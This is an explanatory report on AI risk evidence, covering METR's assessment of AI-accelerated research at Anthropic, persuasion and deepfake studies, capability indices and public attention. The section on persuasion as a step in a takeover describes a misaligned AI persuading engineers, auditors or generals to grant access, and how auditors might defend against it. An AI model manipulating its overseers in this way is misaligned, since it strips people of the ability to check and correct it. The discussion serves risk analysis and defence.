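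In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asked how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If compute growth has not sped up, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find when people use them up faster, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

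In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is strikingly close to Cotra's figure, but METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. The staff may also have misjudged AI's effect on their own work, as the open-source developers did.

Cotra's figure is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's 2.5. Kwa was writing about the spring and counted only help with coding, so the figures should differ somewhat, but a fourfold difference is large. Either the help from AI grew very quickly over the summer, something else caused part of the acceleration, or at least one of these simple formulas is wrong.

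Most of the evidence that might decide between these possibilities is missing. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings in the assessment, but readers cannot check it.

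Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. For anyone worried about an AI race, the risk of speeding up other laboratories is a better reason for secrecy than most. But the secrecy still leaves the public relying on an evaluator that depends on companies for access, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

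The result changed many people's expectations. Mowshowitz says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was less surprised because people at the AI labs had been saying much the same for some time.

### A late arrival?

The most interesting objection comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), who accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes the reason. It appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and discussed METR's findings after they appeared.

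In the second half of 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast. The change coincided with reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and linked them to reasoning models. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI sped up at that point rather than the whole industry, and because OpenAI led the field, its trend became the trend for the best models. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024, but they began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. That change is visible in Epoch's ordinary index without any internal models.

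OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, at different times. If coding agents had produced a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the leading edge should now be moving four times as fast as it was before 2024, not twice as fast. Agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. Perhaps Anthropic got large-scale reasoning training to work about a year later than OpenAI.

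Several of METR's own findings fit this account. The speed-up falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, as one would expect if some of those developers had sped up earlier. METR also noted that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make Anthropic's later increase look larger than it is. It attributed much of the original change to factors other than AI.

The two accounts differ most on why Anthropic's progress stayed fast. METR thinks other factors started the acceleration and AI now causes most of it. Cotra's reasoning supports this, because the speedup from a one-off improvement should fade as ideas get harder to find, unless research labour keeps growing faster. But OpenAI's trend stayed steep after 2024, apparently without much help from agents at first, which suggests that a new training method can raise the pace for quite a while.

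OpenAI is close to a test of whether coding agents drive AI progress. It had its speed-up from reasoning in 2024 and now uses coding agents heavily, so if agents drive progress, it should be speeding up again. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites data that OpenAI published on 18 November as a reason to doubt METR. Researchers' use of agents had grown by around 900% since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

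The coding bottleneck seems to explain why there is far more code but only slightly more research. This pattern is weaker evidence about progress itself, because researchers might be running better experiments rather than more of them, and a chip shortage could be limiting how many they can run.

On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's account explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration at least as well as AI assistance does. It explains the acceleration in October 2026 less well, because METR saw internal evidence pointing to AI, and researchers described specific ways AI had changed their work. An AI share of 80% is believable, but a much lower one would also fit everything Anthropic let METR publish. Evidence from the next year should help distinguish the two explanations. A speed-up from shifting computing power towards reasoning training should eventually level off, because a company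 can keep doing this only until most of its computing power is there. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the pace should keep rising.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The dispute about causes matters in practice because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on the cause. The policy defines a doubling of the pace as two years of progress at the baseline rate within a single year. The baseline takes account of the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so a speed-up entirely from hiring or reasoning training would not count.

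Anthropic's view changed within about two weeks in the autumn of 2026. In its stock market filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress.

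One day earlier, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it either observes or expects.

Cotra, by contrast, thought METR's figures were already enough to conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it.

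A company can make a good case for acting on expectations. Benchmark scores describe research that has already happened, so a company that waits for the trend to become clear will apply its safeguards late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than benchmarks. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its forecasts were among the material it had removed from METR's assessment five days earlier.

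## How dangerous are chat, images and video?

Automated research would do most of its damage through the models it produced, but chatbots and image generators act on people directly, and hundreds of millions already use them. Nobody can take or hold power without the cooperation of many others, and people decide whether to cooperate partly based on what they see and hear. Someone who could use AI to control what people see and hear might end a country's political freedom without using a weapon.

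The four main worries are mass persuasion, fabricated evidence in a crisis, the loss of shared facts, and emotional dependence on chatbots. For any of them to cause a catastrophe, several things would have to go wrong in turn, some much more plausible than others.

### Mass persuasion

Mass persuasion leads to catastrophe only if chatbots can change minds, their arguments reach much of the public, the new opinions last until people act on them, and later elections cannot reverse the outcome.

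The evidence for the first step is strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

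| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI that beat them. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were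 false.

People who talked to an AI also gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did. People who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave only about 7 pence more than the control group.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, made about four and a half months after the first.

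Other survey experiments also find that AI persuades well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two, with 19,145 people, in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But people in such experiments have agreed to discuss the subject, whereas most people who open a chatbot want help with something else.

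In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group got a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

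Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero in a study of that size. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert arguments had a barely detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

Part of the gap arises because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this explains only a factor of about two. Among people who did get a covert argument, the estimated effect was still a fifth as large as the open conversation's.

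Timing and length probably explain much of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. Where an opening had come up within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of getting an argument rose to two-fifths of the open conversation's, though people who discuss economics the day before a survey may be unusual in other ways. The covert arguments were also brief, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, an aside in a conversation about something else will have little effect.

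A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users might notice. Even this restrained version made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. People also seldom raise politics themselves. In the last week of September 2026, with the midterms approaching, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, though, and a company might get a larger effect by also training the model to persuade.

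Reaching people is therefore the weakest of the steps tested so far. This fits *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which found no evidence of AI persuasion at work outside the laboratory, although campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to the technology. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, so this finding is only moderately reassuring. A one-point shift could also decide a close election. But the winner would face another election unless they abolished elections, which would require control of courts, police and soldiers as well as a slight advantage in public opinion.

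### Fabricated evidence in a crisis

A fake video might do more damage in an hour than a persuasive chatbot does in a year. Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are close to war and a fake video shows one side's leader ordering an attack. To cause a war, the video would have to reach people who can start one, and they would have to believe it over their other sources and act before anyone exposed it.

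The least likely step is that a government would believe the fake. Governments can check a clip using satellites, radar, spies and direct lines to each other, and they have good reason to distrust one of unknown origin. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, Zelensky quickly denied it, and Ukraine kept fighting.

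A fake made today would look much better, and crowds have fewer ways to check one than governments do. A convincing video of a massacre could start riots, and leaders might feel forced to respond to the riots even if they knew the video was false. This is the best argument for moving video generation to the dangerous side of the provisional map. But the scenario still requires a situation already close to disaster, where a rumour or an old photograph with a false caption might be enough.

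### Fakes and AI advertising in elections

Elections provide the best record of what fakes do in practice. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, to mislead voters on a large scale. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Stockwell (2024), at the Alan Turing Institute, counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined, and found no evidence that these cases had changed a result. Counts of viral cases miss fakes shared in private messages, and a small effect on votes would be hard to detect, but a large one would probably have been noticeable.

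Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The count is by the journalism institute Poynter, and Nieman Lab reported it in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). Groups affiliated with the Republicans ran about 90% of the ads. Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue, as Fortune described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

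These figures measure use, and the effect on votes could range from none to large. Campaigns might have spent the same money promoting ads made without AI. Political ads usually have small effects on what voters think of a candidate, and using AI for the background footage is unlikely to change that. A fabricated monologue could have a larger effect on viewers who believe it is real, so the missing labels are more worrying than the total spending.

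### Loss of shared facts

Even if no single fake succeeds, a steady supply of them could leave people unable to agree on what is true. This would become catastrophic only if AI led many people to believe false things, those beliefs spread and survived correction, and society therefore failed at something vital, such as containing a pandemic or accepting an election result.

AI can create false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers let the chatbot lie and told it to argue either for or against the theory. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard it argue for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than people who heard it argue against.

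The weakest step seems to be the spread and survival of false beliefs. A later correction reversed the effect, and the case for a conspiracy hardly changed participants' mock social media posts, while the case against it improved them a lot. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. However, researchers can make sure that everyone in an experiment sees the correction. Outside experiments, many people never see it or distrust whoever issued it. People may also learn to dismiss real evidence as fake, which correcting individual falsehoods does not help with.

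This kind of damage would be slow and hard to distinguish from distrust with other causes. It seems more likely to weaken a society's response to a catastrophe than to cause one by itself.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some people rely on a chatbot for comfort or company. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

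To cause a catastrophe, such attachments would have to influence how people act in public life and move many of them in the same direction, and an AI or its owner would have to exploit this before anyone intervened. There has been one small example of attachment influencing public action. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in ChatGPT. Users protested, many because they were attached to it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

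Attachment can therefore affect whether a company switches a model off, which matters for loss of control. But OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The weakest step in the argument is from private attachment to collective action on anything larger. The protesters wanted a familiar companion back, and most of them might not have defended a model they knew to be dangerous, let alone supported a coup.

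### Harm to victims and catastrophic scale

AI-made media does most of its known damage to individuals. Anyone with a photograph of a classmate or colleague can use AI to make a sexual image of them, and the victims are mostly women and girls. The image can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake, so better detection would not prevent the harm. Fraudsters also use AI to imitate the voices and faces of relatives and managers. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues but were all fakes.

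Severity to victims means how badly an event hurts the people it happens to. Catastrophic scale depends on how many people the event hurts and whether society can recover. A sexual deepfake may do lasting damage to its victim's life, but even with a thousand such victims, courts, hospitals and elections would still work.

Fraud is a less obvious case because its losses add up. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Reaching $200 billion would take 8,000 frauds the size of the one against Arup. That many could conceivably happen over several years, but the losses would come separately, and banks and police would have time to respond.

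A list of catastrophic risks is a poor guide to which harms deserve a law. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The harm to victims is reason enough for such a law, even if it doesn't threaten society as a whole.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

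OpenAI's original safety framework tracked persuasion as a risk. Since April 2025 the company has tracked a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left persuasion to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

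The last two criteria are probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. Propaganda is old, and a society usually has time to notice opinion shifting and argue back. Mowshowitz replied, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that OpenAI was still responsible even if society also needed to respond. He quoted the old framework's highest persuasion threshold, which was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model would be new, and its effects could be immediate and irreversible. OpenAI's criteria justify leaving out persuasion of the strength researchers have measured so far, but not the extreme kind in its old threshold.

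In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that distinction, a threshold for manipulation need not treat every good argument as a hazard. The company tests for manipulation with human participants, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes measuring both how prone a model is to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

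Google DeepMind accepts much of the reasoning that could support OpenAI's decision. In its current policy, it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other misuse and considers social defences viable. But it uses these points to argue against very burdensome security measures, and it keeps its threshold for manipulation, which it labels "exploratory" because the research is at an early stage. Keeping the threshold seems the better choice because the risk could change quickly, and a company that keeps testing is more likely to notice if extreme manipulation becomes possible.

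Neither company appears to have changed its position. Google DeepMind kept the manipulation threshold when it revised its policy in April 2026. OpenAI did not mention persuasion in August when it announced that it would revise its framework, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still does not include persuasion among the tracked categories.

### Persuasion as one step in a takeover

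An AI or a small group trying to take control might need to persuade only a few people rather than the public, such as an engineer to approve an unusual permission, an auditor to accept an explanation, or a general to wait a day. Reaching people is the weakest step in mass persuasion, but it would not be an obstacle here. A developer's staff, for example, exchange long messages with its models as part of their work and ask them for information.

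Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it. Knowing about the subject gave their participants only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Their experiments suggest that auditors could partly defend themselves by insisting on short answers and checking each claim before reading the next. This would remove the AI's advantage in volume, but it would also make the AI much less useful for fast research.

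Participants in these experiments changed their opinion of a policy or gave away a few pence, but none had to break a rule or betray an employer. An auditor who expects deception should also be harder to fool. But average effects matter less for a plot than for an election, because a plotter can approach several people and needs to succeed with only one who has the right access.

A group that controlled a popular chatbot could also use it to keep the public passive while taking power. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but an AI told to strengthen those beliefs failed to do so. If this result holds more widely, chatbots would be more useful for making opponents hesitate than for recruiting committed supporters.

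Outsiders have some chance of catching this in a public chatbot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and the press soon reported it. Velez and colleagues point out that subtler persuasion must also show up in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could look for it by asking the same questions regularly. They can't do this with a model that only the developer's staff can use, and those staff are the people a misaligned AI or a plotting executive would most need to persuade.

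## Can visible and dangerous capabilities come apart?

Developers rarely build separate models for persuasion, coding, hacking and research. A developer usually trains one general model, sells it as a chatbot and a coding tool, and gives it to its own researchers. If training improves every ability at once, anyone who notices the chatbot getting better also has evidence that the research agents are getting better. Distinguishing visible capabilities from dangerous ones would then be of little use, because no company could improve one kind without improving the other.

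### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. Most benchmarks soon stop distinguishing between models, because early models fail nearly every task and later ones pass nearly every task. A capability index avoids this problem by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. Anthropic has its own index, whose scores METR analysed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach behind Epoch AI's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

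Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on it rise with capability, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores it has, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models link the tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

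A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If scores on ten benchmarks were uncorrelated and there were enough models, the best sum would capture little more than a tenth of that variation.

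Early studies found far more than that. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component captured nearly 80% of the variation among 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that one component captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks.

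### Why one factor explains so much

Part of the reason is that companies train newer models with more computing power and data, which improves performance on almost every task. Among the models without chat training that Ren and colleagues studied, ranking by general score gave nearly the same order as ranking by training compute.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines every skill, so a developer can only raise or lower them all together. In the "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The difference matters for safety because a company could build a better chatbot without also building a better hacker in the contingent world, but not in the deep one.

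Epoch found some evidence for the contingent world. One component captured about half of the variation in its data. The next, which was only borderline significant, separated models good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end, which fits the company's focus on coding. The separation is modest and can shrink. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that two recent Claude models had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores, though they kept their advantage in software.

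### Has the pattern held for agents?

An agent has to follow a plan over many steps, use tools and recover from its own mistakes, none of which a quiz tests directly. But Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from its results on ordinary tests, using a formula fitted to weaker models. Programming scores carried a lot of weight in the formula.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar with newer agents. It used a model's answers to short questions selected from 19 cheap benchmarks to predict the model's scores on four agent benchmarks. With each of 14 models held out in turn, the average error was under 4 percentage points, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the two kinds of score are linked, although the sample is small and three of the four agent benchmarks concern software.

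*APTBench* (2025) seems to contradict that result. It found that scores on familiar tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding predicted agent performance poorly, perhaps because many models had reached similarly high scores. Both results can be right, because ordinary questions can help predict agent performance, but only if someone finds the ones that still separate good models from better ones. A member of the public who chats with two models and finds both excellent has not found those questions.

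*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest data, combining results from 30 benchmarks. One component explained 54.8% of the variation between models across five kinds of agent task, and it took three components to explain 80%. Across individual benchmarks, one component explained only 25% to 33.5%. The researchers filled gaps in the data with averages, which tends to make benchmarks look less related than they are.

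*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that, on a fixed set of four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. The last group contained just four models, so this is weak evidence at most. General ability still links visible skills to hidden ones, but it probably explains less of the difference between models than it did in 2024. Newer studies also use more varied tests, so it is hard to tell how far the models themselves have diverged.

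### A visible score as a proxy for a hidden ability

Suppose an outsider knows a model's score on a public test and wants to estimate an ability that only the company can measure. If the two have a correlation of r across models and both follow a bell curve, the remaining uncertainty is √(1 − r²) times the original standard deviation. A correlation of 0.9 leaves about 44% of the original uncertainty, and a correlation of 0.6 leaves 80%.

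If the hidden ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the model's public score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that its hidden ability is 10r points above average. The table applies this to correlations that Epoch AI measured between benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.6 added for comparison.

| Correlation | What it describes | Best guess | Remaining standard deviation | Chance the hidden ability is above average |
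|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Epoch's index and a typical benchmark within it | +9.0 | 4.4 | 98% |
| 0.79 | Two benchmarks in the same field | +7.9 | 6.1 | 90% |
| 0.68 | Two benchmarks in different fields | +6.8 | 7.3 | 82% |
| 0.60 | Hypothetical | +6.0 | 8.0 | 77% |

The top row overstates how well the index predicts hidden ability, because the index already includes the benchmark it is predicting. Even in that row, the hidden ability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 17.5 points above average. A public score can therefore show that a model is probably strong at a hidden ability, but it is a poor way to tell whether the model has crossed a particular capability threshold.

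Comparing the newest models is even harder. Epoch warns that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover many years of models, since a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost everything. If the correlation is 0.9 across all models, but public scores vary only a quarter as much among the latest ones, the same underlying relationship would give a correlation of about 0.46 among the latest models.

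In 2024, a chatbot's visible capability was a good proxy for its dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity rose with general capability, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.88. However, the laboratory trial with novices showed that knowledge is only part of what an attack requires.

The quality of a chatbot barely predicts how safely the model behaves. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared users' ratings of models with how safely the models acted in tests covering areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. The correlation was about 0.10, so knowing a model's rating leaves more than 99% of the uncertainty about how safely it acts. Safety tests don't predict one another well either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks of agent safety. Loss of control depends on both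 what a model can do and what it tends to do, and chatbot quality is a very poor guide to the second factor.

### What weakens the proxy

Benchmark scores barely rise once they are near the maximum, even when a model improves. In the index formula, a gain in capability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 98.2% to only 99.3%. Many users probably notice little improvement in everyday chat for a similar reason, since the previous model could already answer their questions.

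Strict grading can hide progress when scores are low. In a legal benchmark that Krsteski and colleagues ran, each task had at least 23 requirements, and an agent passed only if it met all of them. Agents passed 0.17% of the time, although they met about 29% of the requirements on average. Someone who saw only the pass rate would think the agents could do almost nothing, and might later mistake steady improvement for a sudden jump.

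Epoch AI notes that training for a particular test can make a model look better than it is, while a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. For example, Epoch's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the group had to add 34 to measure hacking separately. By February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. Both models were also ahead of Epoch's cyber trend. Someone who followed only the general index could have underestimated the change.

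### How capabilities separate

Training on tasks with checkable answers is one reason visible and dangerous capabilities can separate. A computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests, so a developer can have a model attempt millions of coding problems and reward the successes. Nobody can check as easily whether a business plan is wise. In the data Krsteski and colleagues collected, programming improved faster than any other kind of agent task between 2024 and 2026, and professional office work had the lowest scores in 2026. This would be expected if checkable answers speed up training, though these kinds of task differ in many other ways.

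The same model can perform differently depending on its tools and the software around it. This software turns the model's text into actions, returns the results and controls the model's memory. Krsteski and colleagues treat it as part of the agent, because one model can get substantially different scores with different software. A chat user could therefore use the same model as a company's researchers and still have little idea of what it does with a command line and well-designed tools.

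Differences in computing budgets add to the gap. Epoch AI reports scores of 66%, 77% and 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same graduate-level science test, probably because it let the model reason for different lengths of time. A developer can also run many more attempts at once than a paying customer, who faces prices and usage limits. If an agent solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, a customer who tries once will usually fail, but a company that tries 50 times has about a 99.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^50).

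The company benefits only if it can recognise the successful attempt. It can recognise working code, a valid formal proof or a working cyber exploit, but it cannot easily pick out the most persuasive of 50 speeches without testing them on people. Extra computing power therefore widens the gap most in coding, mathematics and hacking. AI research falls in between, because a company can measure whether a small experiment worked but may need an expensive training run to learn whether the idea works at scale.

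These separations weaken the objection to distinguishing visible from dangerous capabilities, but they don't refute it. Progress in chat is still a sign of progress elsewhere, but what customers see is a poor guide to how much, especially in the skills that raise the most concern.

### Video as the hard case

The argument from a shared model is weakest for video, because a company's video generator is often a separate model from the one behind its chatbot and coding agent. OpenAI's Sora was a separate model of this kind. When OpenAI introduced it in February 2024, it presented video generation as a promising path to general simulators of the physical world.

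The reasoning is that a model cannot predict the next second of a video well unless it has learned something about how objects move. A robot could use such a model to compare possible actions before trying one, and a company could use it to generate practice situations that would be slow or dangerous to film. If this worked, video would have a technical link to catastrophic risk, because capable robots could, for example, do the laboratory work that still limits an AI-assisted biological attack.

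OpenAI kept this aim when it announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. The research team "continues to focus on world simulation research to advance robotics", a spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The statement shows what the company hoped for, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

There is better evidence that learning from video can help robots. In 2025 Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. It could then use robot arms to pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. But V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed description of what happens next and does not produce watchable clips, so its success is stronger evidence that training on video helps robots than that building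 video generators does.

The evidence on video generators is mixed. Google DeepMind researchers reported in September 2025 that the company's generator, Veo 3, could solve simple mazes and outline objects in a picture without being trained specifically for those tasks. Earlier that year, a test called Physics-IQ compared generated clips with film of real physical events. The generators reproduced the physics very poorly, and those that made more realistic-looking video were no more accurate. Newer generators may do better, but the result is still a reason not to treat a convincing clip as proof of an accurate simulation.

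Video training is less likely to help with coding or AI research. In Epoch's 2025 data, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 33% on a test of simple physical scenes, about what guessing would give, while GPT-5 scored 66%. Yet Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly ahead on a test of common-sense reasoning, and Anthropic's models were already known for agentic coding. A model evidently did not need to understand moving objects to be a strong coding agent. Video training might still help such a model a little, but the technical case for video as a dangerous capability is strongest in robotics.

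## Does public attention follow the danger?

Customers see too little of a model to judge its most dangerous abilities, so public attention could easily settle on the wrong ones. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in January 2025 that this had already happened. AI was improving quickly at graduate-level science, programming and machine-learning research, but most people do none of this work. They noticed instead that a chatbot still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

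Lovely's main evidence was the quiet reception of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. The model beat earlier records on several very hard tests, often by ten percentage points or more, but many mainstream news sites did not mention it in the following weeks. Lovely added in The Obsolete Newsletter that, the day after the announcement, four large news organisations had headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down.

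This evidence is only suggestive. Lovely did not count articles, and the announcement came just before Christmas. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, so reporters could not try the model when its scores were announced. They also had some reason to be cautious about the scores. OpenAI reported about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the released model scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

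The broader argument has held up better, because the abilities Lovely listed have kept improving. The table's later figures for Anthropic come from Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

| Ability | As Lovely described it | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | Better than human experts | Above 90% by the end of 2025, with little room left to improve |
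| Fixing problems in real software | About 72%, up from 4.4% a year earlier | Above 80% by November 2025 |
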